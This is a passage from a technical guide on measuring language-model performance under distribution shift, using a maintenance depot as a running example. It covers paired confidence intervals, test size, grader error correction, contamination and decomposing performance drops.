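A model that does badly on familiar material has little performance to lose, as with the weaker agents in the AGNI tests. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%, a model that scores 52% on the reference set can show almost no drop on unfamiliar material.

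Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, give real examples of this. They compared fine-tuned models with chat models that received four worked examples in the prompt. For the chat models, "familiar" means that the worked examples came from the same subject area as the test items. Scores run from 0 to 100:

| Task and model | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Gap |
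|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, Llama 2 (70B) | 36.6 | 36.0 | 0.6 |
| Question answering, best fine-tuned model | 83.7 | 83.5 | 0.2 |
| Opinions on product features, GPT-4 | 51.0 | 47.9 | 3.1 |
| Opinions on product features, best fine-tuned model | 74.4 | 47.2 | 27.2 |

Llama 2 lost almost nothing on question answering, but it scored poorly on both familiar and unfamiliar material. On the second task, the fine-tuned model lost 27 points and GPT-4 lost 3, but they scored within a point of each other on unfamiliar material. A buyer who chose the model with the smaller loss would have given up 23 points on familiar material for almost no gain on unfamiliar material. These models are outdated, but the same calculation applies to any model. *Effective robustness* addresses part of the problem by comparing a model's score on unfamiliar material with the score expected from its performance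 on familiar material.

### The uncertainty of a paired gap

Another 200 items would have given a somewhat different gap. To estimate how different, the depot needs to know what happened to each pair:

| | Shorthand right | Shorthand wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language right | 140 | 36 |
| Plain language wrong | 8 | 16 |

The model lost 36 answers when the wording changed and gained 8, for a net loss of 28. The other 156 pairs gave the same result in both versions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty from the difference within each pair. If b is the number of lost answers, c the number gained and n the number of pairs, the standard error of the gap is

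SE = √{ [(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / (n − 1) }.

The standard error here is √[(0.22 − 0.0196)/199] ≈ 0.0317, or 3.17 percentage points. The 95% interval is 14 ± 1.96 × 3.17, or about 7.8 to 20.2 points. If the depot treated the two sets as separate samples, the interval would widen to about 6.4 to 21.6 points. Pairing narrows the interval most when the same items tend to be hard in both versions.

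The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. O'Brien makes the same point about right-or-wrong scoring in general, and adds that the items must also be interchangeable. Suppose instead that the depot wrote its items in groups of five, each group based on one work order. If a work order contains an obscure term, the model may fail on all five items for the same reason, so they provide less information than five unrelated items. For groups of m items whose differences have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

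√[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.2, the interval widens by a factor of √1.8 ≈ 1.34, to about 5.7–22.3 points. The depot can still conclude that shorthand lowers the score, but the true loss could be small or very large.

Real benchmarks can show a larger effect. Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

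When groups differ in size, resampling is easier than using a formula. A program draws 40 work orders at random from the depot's 40, allowing repeats, and calculates the gap from all the items in each work order drawn. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. Tighidet and colleagues resampled whole documents because questions about the same document are not independent. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) supports both pairing and grouping.

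### How many pairs to write

Experts' time is expensive, so it helps to calculate the size of the test beforehand. The usual aim is 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, Miller's formula for one run per version simplifies to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²,

where δ is the smallest gap that matters and v is the variance of the differences, which is close to the share of pairs with one right and one wrong answer. If 15% of pairs disagree in this way and the depot wants to detect a 5-point gap, it needs 7.84 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 470 pairs. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.2, it needs 1.8 times as many, or about 850. A 10-point gap would take only about 120 independent pairs. A small pilot can supply a rough estimate of the share that disagree.

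A test with few items per cell can detect only large losses. With 40 pairs in a cell, and different outcomes within a quarter of the pairs, the smallest gap the depot could reliably detect is about 22 percentage points. It is better to combine cells that test the same contrast, such as plain words against local terms, across several formats.

A gap that is not statistically significant doesn't show that a system is robust. If the depot can tolerate a loss of 5 points, it should check that the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below 5. An interval from −3 to 11 points includes zero, but it also includes losses the depot would not accept.

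### Measuring what a remedy recovers

The depot then repeats the shorthand test with a glossary in the prompt, and the model gets 168 items right. This recovers 20 of the 28 net lost answers and leaves a gap of 4 points. The recovery fraction, calculated as in AGNI, is 20/28 ≈ 0.71.

The 20 is also a net figure. The glossary might have fixed 20 answers and broken none, or fixed 30 and broken 10. In the second case, someone should find out why the extra text caused new errors. The fraction also becomes unreliable when the original gap is small. If the net loss had been only four answers, two lucky guesses would look like a 50% recovery.

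### Source drop and target drop

Many tests have no pairs, because the reference and shifted sets come from different places and may differ in difficulty. Calderon and colleagues separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliar material with a third score, which shows how well a model does on the shifted material after adapting to it:

- Source drop = reference score − shifted score.
- Target drop = shifted score after adaptation − shifted score.

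Suppose a model scores 88 on a published maintenance exam and 70 on questions from the depot's own log. After fine-tuning on other questions from that log, it scores 78 on the same test questions. The source drop is 88 − 70 = 18 points, and the target drop is 78 − 70 = 8 points. The other 10 points of the source drop reflect harder material, since even the fine-tuned model scores that much lower on the log than the original did on the exam.

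This split depends on how well the adaptation worked. With too few training examples, the adapted score would be too low, and the depot would attribute to difficulty a loss that better training could have removed. Fine-tuning may also teach the model local facts missing from the questions, so the 8 points may not all come from better reading.

The two drops can have opposite signs. If a model scores 70 on the exam, 75 on the log and 85 on the log after adaptation, its source drop is −5 (70 − 75) and its target drop is 10 (85 − 75). The model loses 10 points on the log to unfamiliarity, but it still scores higher there than on the exam because the log is an easier test.

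Calderon and colleagues measured both drops in more than 14,000 shifts, using seven tasks and 21 models, including GPT-4. On most tasks, fine-tuned models showed positive values for both drops in more than half of the shifts. A large source drop often meant that the new material was harder. On five of the seven tasks, the difference in difficulty accounted for 75% to 96% of the variation in the source drop. Part of that relationship follows from the definition, because the source drop equals the target drop plus the difference in difficulty.

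The study's results on prediction are more useful to a buyer. A fine-tuned model's score on familiar material was a poor predictor of its score on new material, with average rank correlations between −0.28 and 0.31 depending on the task. The score of a model trained on the new material was a better predictor on every task, with a correlation of at least 0.68 on five of the seven. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it supports collecting even a small set of marked items from the site.

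### Repeated runs

According to *evalci*, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes this *prediction noise* from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of items. Averaging several runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

When Wang compared pairs of models, prediction noise was usually the larger of the two sources of noise. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models had to differ by about 11 points for a significant result without pairing and with one run per model. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and averaging over several runs as well reduced it to between 2 and 4. Extra runs take computing time but no expert time, so they are often the easiest way to improve a small test.

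Repeating runs reduces the variance of a score only to a limited extent. Miller works through a case in which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. Compared with one run per item, two runs reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

The depot should average the runs of each item before it calculates an interval. Five runs of 200 items still cover only 200 items, and counting them as 1,000 would make the interval far too narrow. The spread between runs can't replace the interval, because a model that always gave the same answers would show no spread, yet its score would still change with a different set of items.

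Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to make its answers more consistent, because this changes the model's behaviour and can shift its average score. Testers should use the temperature setting that staff will use.

### Partial credit and the cost of errors

Some answers are partly right. A grader might give half a point for identifying a pump's status and half for correctly deciding whether to fit it. The paired method still works, using the difference in points for each item instead of lost and gained answers. Miller notes that the standard formula for right-or-wrong scores usually gives intervals too wide for fractional scores.

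Partial credit can hide a serious failure. A model that correctly reports a missing certificate but approves the pump anyway would get half a point for an answer that could put an unapproved part on an aircraft. The depot should therefore report the share of correct decisions separately. If the model may decline to answer, the depot should also report the share of questions the model answered and its accuracy on those questions, called *selective accuracy*.

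Errors also differ in cost. The depot can combine error rates from the test with the monthly volumes and hours lost per error from its ranking of shifts. Here are two systems:

| Shift | Inputs per month | Hours lost per error | System A: errors | System A: hours lost | System B: errors | System B: hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised torque table | 5 | 200 | 40% | 400 | 20% | 200 |
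| Local meaning of "serviceable" | 40 | 20 | 30% | 240 | 30% | 240 |
| Stock list without headings | 150 | 3 | 10% | 45 | 20% | 90 |
| Abbreviations | 600 | 0.5 | 5% | 15 | 15% | 45 |
| Total | 795 | | 59 errors | 700 | 133 errors | 575 |

System B makes more than twice as many errors as System A, but the depot loses 125 fewer hours a month with it. This result depends almost entirely on the torque table, where System A makes two errors a month and System B makes one. The test should therefore include a much larger share of torque questions than the monthly inputs do, because otherwise a few lucky answers could decide the purchase.

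### Graders that do not know the jargon

Testers often use a second language model to grade free-text answers. If that model can't interpret the site's jargon, it may mark correct answers wrong, even when given the answer key.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct answers in answer keys with wrong ones and told model graders to mark answers according to the key. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would get by giving every answer the same mark. The graders' accuracy fell most on answers that matched the altered key, which they often rejected because the key contradicted what they had learned in training. Detailed instructions and worked examples didn't solve the problem. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points in any of the eight main comparisons.

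Unlike these altered keys, a depot's answer key is correct at the depot, but it creates a similar conflict with what the grader has learned. A grader that takes "serviceable" to mean ready for use might reject the correct answer "No, it is still waiting for its certificate".

Errors like this can create a gap or enlarge a real one. Two rates describe a grader: its *sensitivity*, the share of right answers it accepts, and its *specificity*, the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the true score is θ, the grader will report

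p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose the depot's grader is less reliable on shorthand:

| | Plain language | Shorthand |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 88% | 74% |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 88% |
| Specificity | 95% | 90% |
| Score according to the grader | 86.8% | 67.7% |

The grader reports a gap of 19 points instead of 14. If the depot knows both rates, it can recover the true scores:

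θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The correction has to use separate rates for the two conditions. Applying the plain-language rates to the shorthand answers would give a corrected shorthand score of 67.4% and a gap of 20.6 points, which is worse than making no correction.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case when comparing two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw marks from two graders put it about 12 points behind. Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with rates from one shared set of marked answers widened the gap to between 22 and 33 points. The same arithmetic applies when comparing scores on two versions of the same questions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026)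 likewise warns of bias when a grader's performance is uneven across a test set.

### Checking a model grader against experts

The following check shows whether a site can rely on a model grader:

1. Sample answers separately from the reference and shifted sets, and from each system under comparison. Include plenty of wrong answers, since a good system produces few.
2. Have at least three experts mark each answer independently, without seeing the grader's marks.
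3. Settle the experts' disagreements and calculate the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each set, with intervals.
4. Compare the grader's agreement with individual experts to the experts' agreement with one another.
5. Read the answers on which the grader and the experts disagree.

Overall agreement with experts isn't enough to evaluate a model used as a grader, because it doesn't separate wrong answers accepted from right answers rejected. In *QuArch* (2025), a test of computer architecture, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each graded a different set of 100 answers and agreed with experts on 90. Claude accepted only 3 of 45 wrong answers but rejected 7 of 55 right ones. Gemini, which was grading its own answers, accepted 8 of 28 wrong ones. The researchers also saw some small models add relevant-sounding jargon to answers they didn't understand, so a test of how well a model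 grades jargon should include fluent wrong answers.

A grader can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, a grader agreed with people 88.3% of the time, but nearly all its errors were right answers marked wrong. GPT-4o scored 62.1% when marked by the grader and 72.0% when marked by people.

Step 4 matters because experts disagree too. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined three studies of software quality that had compared model graders with the median of several people's ratings. They left out one person at a time and measured how well that person agreed with the rest. Overall, the best grader from each study did worse than the people, and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement. The ratings were judgements, such as how readable a piece of code is, and questions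 with one right answer should be easier to grade.

Agreement among several model graders doesn't replace this comparison. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave one Thai bar exam answer 1, 7 and 8 points, while three models gave it between 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave 1 point objected that the answer omitted the decisive section of the law, while another accepted that section as implied. The models' agreement didn't show which examiner was right. A dispute like this at a depot calls for a clearer marking rule before anyone blames the grader.

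Statistical tests can turn the comparison into a yes-or-no decision. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) leaves out each expert in turn and tests whether the model matches the remaining experts about as well as the omitted expert does. It needs at least three experts and 50 to 100 items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts this test for cases where different experts mark different items. It repeatedly draws three human marks per item, replaces one with the model's mark, and checks whether disagreement rises by no more than 10%.

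About 100 items were often enough in the researchers' experiments. Graders passed in 35.3% of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 47.3% when the researchers used the best of five prompting methods for each. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the best method was chosen after the results were known. A site should also run the test separately on the reference and shifted answers, since a grader could pass on the combined set despite being worse at marking shorthand.

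For a small test, a model grader may save no work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval for corrected scores that includes the uncertainty in the grader's own error rates. In the depot example, suppose experts estimate those rates by marking 200 shorthand answers, 100 right and 100 wrong. The corrected shorthand score then has a margin of about ±10.5 points. If the experts instead marked all 200 shorthand answers in the test, the margin would be about ±6.1. Even an unlimited number of machine-marked answers would reduce the first margin only to about ±6.4. A grader that accepted 97% of right answers and rejected 95% of wrong ones would lower that limit to about ±2.9, so a good grader is worthwhile when there are thousands of answers to mark.

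Better still, testers can reduce the number of answers that need judgement. Tighidet and colleagues had a program accept exact matches and sent only the remaining answers to a model grader. People agreed with the grader on all 200 answers they checked, though its error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence. The depot could ask the model to end each answer with "fit" or "do not fit". A program could then mark that line without having to interpret "serviceable", and the experts could spend their time on the reasons.

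## Interpreting the gap

Suppose a model scores 88% on a reference set and 74% on a shifted set. The 14-point gap shows that the model did worse, but not why. Unfamiliar inputs are one possible cause, and at least six others can produce the same figures:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar words, situation or layout | Explain the unfamiliar feature and run the items again | The score recovers |
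| Harder items | Have competent people answer both sets | Their scores fall too |
| Missing information | Have competent people answer from the model's input alone | They can't answer either |
| Wrong answer key | Have experts answer the items without seeing the key | They disagree with the key |
| Grading errors | Have experts re-mark a sample from both sets | Their marks give a different gap |
| File-handling faults | Paste the content into the prompt | The score recovers |
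| A reference score raised by contamination | Write a fresh reference set | The reference score falls |

It makes sense to check the answer key and the grading first, because errors there distort every other comparison. Experts should re-mark answers from both sets, including those marked right and those marked wrong. If they re-mark only the failures on the shifted set, they can only raise its score, so the gap will shrink even if the original marking was fair.

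Human scores give a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from difficulty. If experienced staff score 95% on the reference set and 89% on the shifted set, difficulty could explain about 6 points of the model's 14-point gap. The estimate is rough because difficulty differs between people and models. Staff who write shorthand every day, for example, may find it no harder than plain language.

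Explaining an unfamiliar feature, for example by adding a glossary, can improve a model's score without showing why the model did worse before. A glossary explains unfamiliar wording, but it also supplies information the input may have lacked. If a mechanic from another depot can answer without the glossary, the input contained enough information.

Faults can also occur after the model has answered. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes models that scored poorly because the test software couldn't extract their answers. A more lenient program recovered some of those answers. Reading 20 or 30 of the failed outputs is usually enough to notice an extraction problem.

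### When the reference score is too high

Contamination can create a gap even when the model does no worse on unfamiliar inputs. If the reference score drops from 88% to 81% on fresh items of equal difficulty, half of the 14-point gap came from an inflated reference score. The 74% score on the shifted set is unaffected, which is one reason to base a decision on that score rather than on the gap.

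*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested recent models on 20 benchmarks and found that some base models could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving those items zero credit substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the ranking. A model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway, so zero credit probably overcorrects, and the adjusted score is best read as a lower limit.

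A fresh reference set avoids that guesswork. Scale AI wrote GSM1K, school mathematics problems that match the GSM8K benchmark in style and difficulty. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), some leading models scored about the same on both, while some Phi and Mistral models did noticeably worse on the new problems. The gap tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original questions, which is a sign of earlier exposure but doesn't rule out other causes.

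Renaming things in old test items takes less work than writing new ones. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) replaced the concepts in a logic benchmark called ProntoQA, for example changing "animal" to "angel". Leading models could describe ProntoQA when asked, so they had evidently been exposed to it in some form. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro's score with an ordinary prompt rose from 89.7% to 99.3% after the change, while the much smaller Falcon3 10B did significantly worse. Gemini's result shows that a model can have knowledge of a benchmark without its score depending on that knowledge.

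Contamination can also make a model look more robust than it is, if the shifted items are altered versions of well-known ones. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) altered 50 LeetCode programming problems by deleting details, adding jargon or changing words that affect the answer. Six leading models passed an average of 85% of the versions with details deleted when the problem's name was left in, presumably because they recognised the problem. Replacing the name with a neutral word lowered pass rates by 15 to 21 points across the three kinds of change.

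Keeping a test set off the web reduces both risks. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) kept its company reports, questions and answers private until publication, and also compared models with different training cut-offs. A jump in score among models trained after a test set's release would suggest a leak, although newer models may simply be better.

### Splitting a drop into two parts

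Once the marking and the reference score are sound, the remaining drop can have two sources. The new setting may send more of the inputs that the model already found hard, or the model may make more errors on inputs of the same kind. Let Z₀(x) be the average error on inputs like x in the reference setting and Z₁(x) the average error on such inputs in the new setting. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the standard split:

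change in error = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀],

where E₀ and E₁ are averages over the reference inputs and the new ones. The first term applies the old error rates to the new mix of inputs. The second keeps the new mix and changes the error rates.

Take a model that scores 88% on a published maintenance exam and 70% on questions from a depot's log (invented figures):

| Kind of question | Share of exam | Error on exam | Share of log | Error on log |
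|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fault | 80% | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| Two interacting faults | 20% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| All questions | 100% | 12% | 100% | 30% |

With the exam's error rates and the log's mix of questions, the error would be 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 22.5%. The changed mix therefore accounts for 22.5 − 12 = 10.5 points of the drop in accuracy, and the changed error rates account for 30 − 22.5 = 7.5 points. A glossary might reduce the 7.5 points but would do little about the other 10.5, which reflect the model's difficulty with interacting faults in both the exam and the log.

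The split depends partly on convention. Comparing the error rates using the exam's mix would assign 6 points to the error rates and 12 to the mix. The formula also works only if both kinds of question occur in both sets, since otherwise one of the error rates is unknown.

### When the two sets barely overlap

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky developed a method called DISDE for sets that overlap only in part. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), they compare error rates only on inputs that are reasonably common in both settings. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of input x in the reference and new settings, the shared distribution S has a density proportional to

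p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)],

which is small wherever either setting rarely produces x. The drop then has three parts. R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the model's average errors on x in the reference setting P and the new setting Q:

change in error = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The first part of the gap is large if the inputs common to both settings are harder than the reference inputs as a whole. The second part is the change in error on those common inputs from one setting to the other. The third is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the reference setting.

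Nobody can sample from S directly, so the method reweights the items from the two real sets:

1. Train a classifier to tell which set an input came from, using the inputs alone.
2. Give each reference item a weight equal to the classifier's probability that it came from the new set, and each new item a weight equal to the probability that it came from the reference set. (This assumes sets of equal size. Otherwise the weights need an adjustment.)
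3. Calculate the weighted error in each set. These two figures estimate E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q].
4. Subtract to get the three parts.

In one test, Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. The method correctly attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. The relation changed because the researchers had deliberately left out education levels, which differ between the states. Adding education to the data raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

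In another test, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under was used on the general population. The method attributed most of the drop to unfamiliar inputs, and training on all ages raised the accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but had too many young ones, giving the older people more weight was enough to raise the accuracy from 69% to 80%. The easiest remedy therefore depended on which part of the drop was largest.

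The method assumes that the two sets overlap, that the classifier's probabilities are accurate, and that the answers are marked correctly in both sets. A wrong answer key on the shifted set would look like a changed relation between inputs and answers.

The overlap assumption is hard to meet with text. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that such methods remain difficult to apply to images and text. A classifier could probably recognise almost every line of a depot's log by its abbreviations, which would leave too little overlap for a comparison.

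One way to avoid this problem is to describe each item by a few tags, such as fault type, length and author's experience, instead of its full text. DISDE allows this, but the second part then includes everything that differs between items with the same tags, such as shorthand, so a large value would no longer mean that the right answers had changed. The tags can also guide a search for the groups of inputs with the largest losses, which may be more useful to a site than the split.

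### Accuracy on the line

If scores on familiar inputs reliably predicted scores on unfamiliar ones, sites could do much less testing. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that they often did for image models. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, tested each on a familiar set and a shifted set, and plotted one score against the other. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the points often lay close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the familiar score explained 99.7% of the variation in the transformed score on a newly collected set.

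The models still lost accuracy on the new photographs, but the loss was predictable from the line. A model that did better on the old set almost always did better on the new one. Larger models, longer training and more data moved a model along the line but not above it.

The pattern did not hold in a medical test on tissue images from different hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% at a new hospital, so a purchaser could not have used the familiar scores to tell the best of these models from the worst. Miller and colleagues attribute the shift in the images largely to differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue.

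The line can even slope downward, so that models with higher familiar scores do worse on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen when the data contain wrong labels and irrelevant features that a model can use to fit them. The paper proved a version of this for simple linear classifiers, which doesn't establish how often it happens in language models.

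### Effective robustness

Where a line exists, it also provides a standard for judging individual models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced *effective robustness*, the amount by which a model's shifted score exceeds the score expected from its familiar one:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(reference accuracy).

The function β comes from a line fitted to many ordinary models. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) writes it as

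logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)].

Suppose the fit gives w = 1 and b = −1. A model with 95% on the reference set should then score about 87.5% on the shifted set, and a model with 88% should score about 73.0%. Here are two invented models:

| | Reference | Shifted | Gap | Expected shifted score | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 85% | 10 | 87.5% | −2.5 |
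| Model B | 88% | 78% | 10 | 73.0% | +5.0 |

The gaps are equal, but Model B did better on the unfamiliar work than its reference score would suggest, and a researcher would want to know why. A depot should still buy Model A, whose accuracy on that work is 7 points higher.

The measure also needs a good baseline, which requires scores from many comparable models on both sets, and few sites have these. Contamination can also make a model appear less robust than it is, because a model that has seen the reference items gets a higher expected score on the shifted set.

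### What the early language studies found

For fine-tuned language models, Yuan and colleagues found less regular patterns. They varied model size, training time, the amount of training data and the number of trainable parameters, then compared familiar and shifted scores within each BOSS task:

| Pattern | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| Both scores rise together along a line | Sentiment, names of people and places, most tests of toxic language |
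| The shifted score rises slowly, then quickly | Question answering |
| The shifted score falls, then rises | Sentence inference |
| The shifted score falls throughout | Toxic comments rewritten to fool a model |

Where the relationship was linear, scores on shifted data rose more slowly than scores on familiar data, so the gap widened as the models improved. The researchers suggest that models first learn shortcuts, such as matching words between two sentences, and later learn the task itself. That would explain the slow start in question answering and the initial fall in sentence inference. Five training methods meant to improve robustness brought little consistent benefit over ordinary fine-tuning.

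In BOSS, two models also swap rank between datasets. T5-large, fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, scored 90.9% on Amazon and 47.4% on DynaSent. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given instructions but no examples, scored 85.6% and 74.5%. The comparison is biased against T5-large, since DynaSent was included in the benchmark partly because T5-large did poorly on it, but the 27-point difference on DynaSent is too large to dismiss.

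In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used 14 datasets to test whether models that learn a task from fewer examples are also more robust. Some researchers had hoped that such models would rely less on the quirks of those examples. Larger models needed fewer examples on all three tasks but were more robust, on average, only in sentiment analysis. Larger models trained on single sentences from film reviews and tested on whole reviews had lower effective robustness than smaller ones, apparently because size did not help with the longer texts.

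Boglioni and colleagues showed that doing better than expected on one shifted set doesn't guarantee the same on another. Some older shifted sets are also now too easy to be very informative. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) lists dataset pairs where most of the best fine-tuned models scored over 90% on the familiar set and about as well on the shifted one. On a harder pair, even the best of 19 models scored 31 points lower on the shifted set.

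These studies are now mainly of historical interest, because nearly all of the models they tested had learned a task from one labelled dataset, while most current systems have no single training set for the task.

### Do rankings still hold for newer systems?

A 2025 contest in industrial maintenance gave mixed results. Teams built agents to diagnose faults and plan work on equipment such as chillers, and the organisers tested each team's best entry on 11 public scenarios and 11 hidden ones involving new kinds of equipment. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, report the outcome for two separate tracks:

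| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Average hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Rank correlation between the two | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In planning, the average fell by 11 points, but the better teams mostly stayed ahead. In execution, the average hardly changed, but a team's public rank did not predict its hidden rank. The public leader fell from 72.73 to 45.45, and two other teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64. A small average gap is therefore no evidence that the best system on familiar work will be the best on new work.

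Chance could explain much of the reshuffling. Each of the 11 scenarios counts for about 9 points, so the leader's fall amounts to three scenarios. Every team also had to use the same model, LLaMA-3-70B, so the real differences between entries may have been small. The 95% interval for the correlation of −0.13 runs from about −0.64 to 0.45.

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), who give that interval in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, call the execution result only suggestive. They propose judging a benchmark by how well its ranking of agents predicts their ranking on new material, for example by comparing rankings on chillers and on hydraulic pumps. They would accept that their worry about leaderboards is unfounded if the correlation between such rankings generally reached 0.85, but they have not yet run the full study.

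*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) also found limited agreement. Models typically moved six or seven places in the rankings between tests of common sense and more practical tasks, and the top three overlapped little. However, those models date from 2022 to 2024.

One response is to test models on material from the field where they will be used. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, requires data from public administration because differences in language between texts may affect how a model processes them. For question answering, it uses questions about a supplied text, since public employees need answers from specific documents.

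Public rankings can help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but they are weak evidence for choosing among the top few models on it, where a shift of a few places changes which model the buyer picks.

### Do stronger models make local tests unnecessary?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that robustness largely follows from being good at a task, and that researchers could spend less effort measuring it separately. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, each in 24 versions that kept the meaning but changed the wording, the examples, the spacing or the randomness setting. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions. Average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in this measure.

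The relation between accuracy and consistency is partly automatic, because a model that is nearly always right has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers therefore calculated how often all 24 answers to a question would agree if errors were random. On film reviews, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, random errors would produce full agreement on 33% to 54% of questions. The actual figure was 81% to 94%, which suggests that most of the reviews were easy for the models in any form.

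The argument is convincing for rewordings of a task that a model has mastered. The MedLingo results also fit the argument, since the strongest model knew almost all of the published abbreviations. A site with a current model can reasonably spend less on testing typos, paraphrases and standard shorthand.

In one exception within the study, however, two OpenAI models differed by only one point in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, yet the larger gave consistent answers to 78% of them and the smaller to 56%. The study also left out commercial models, tool use and changes that alter the meaning. High accuracy on a public task shows mastery of that task, which may not be the one the site needs.

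Changes in meaning are the main reason to test locally. However strong a model is, it can't supply a private definition or a recent rule change that is missing from its input. Better models may detect more often that something is missing, but only a test with the site's own material can show whether they do.

User behavior is another reason to test locally. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) cites several studies in which models did much worse in use than in evaluation. It attributes the difference to unstated assumptions, such as that users ask clear questions in a single message. On this view, benchmarks are necessary, but a higher score won't help if the benchmark's assumptions don't hold where the model is used.

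Local tests are still necessary with stronger models, but they can be smaller. The items worth keeping are those whose answers depend on terms with site-specific meanings, recent changes, the site's own software or how its staff ask questions.

### What a site may claim

A test supports claims about how the same system handles inputs like those in the shifted set. The system includes the model version, instructions, glossary, file handling and interface. The interface is easy to overlook. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on tests of models such as GPT 5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6. If staff will use a chat window, a score obtained through the API is only indirect evidence.

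The site should set its minimum score before the test and apply it to the lower end of the confidence interval, not to the score itself. Suppose the minimum is 80% and a system's true accuracy is 78%. On 200 independent items, the system has about a 27% chance of scoring 80% or more. If the lower end of a 95% interval has to reach 80%, a system with a true accuracy of 80% passes only about 2.5% of the time, and a worse one passes even less often. However, a small test will also reject some good systems under this rule.

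As an example, a depot with a minimum of 80% tests a model on shorthand with a glossary. The intervals allow for several items coming from the same work order:

| Document type | Correct | Score | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault reports | 92 of 100 | 92% | 82–97% | Accept |
| Parts requests | 51 of 60 | 85% | 69–93% | Test more items |
| Handover notes | 25 of 40 | 62.5% | 42–79% | Reject |
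| All | 168 of 200 | 84% | 76–90% | No general approval |

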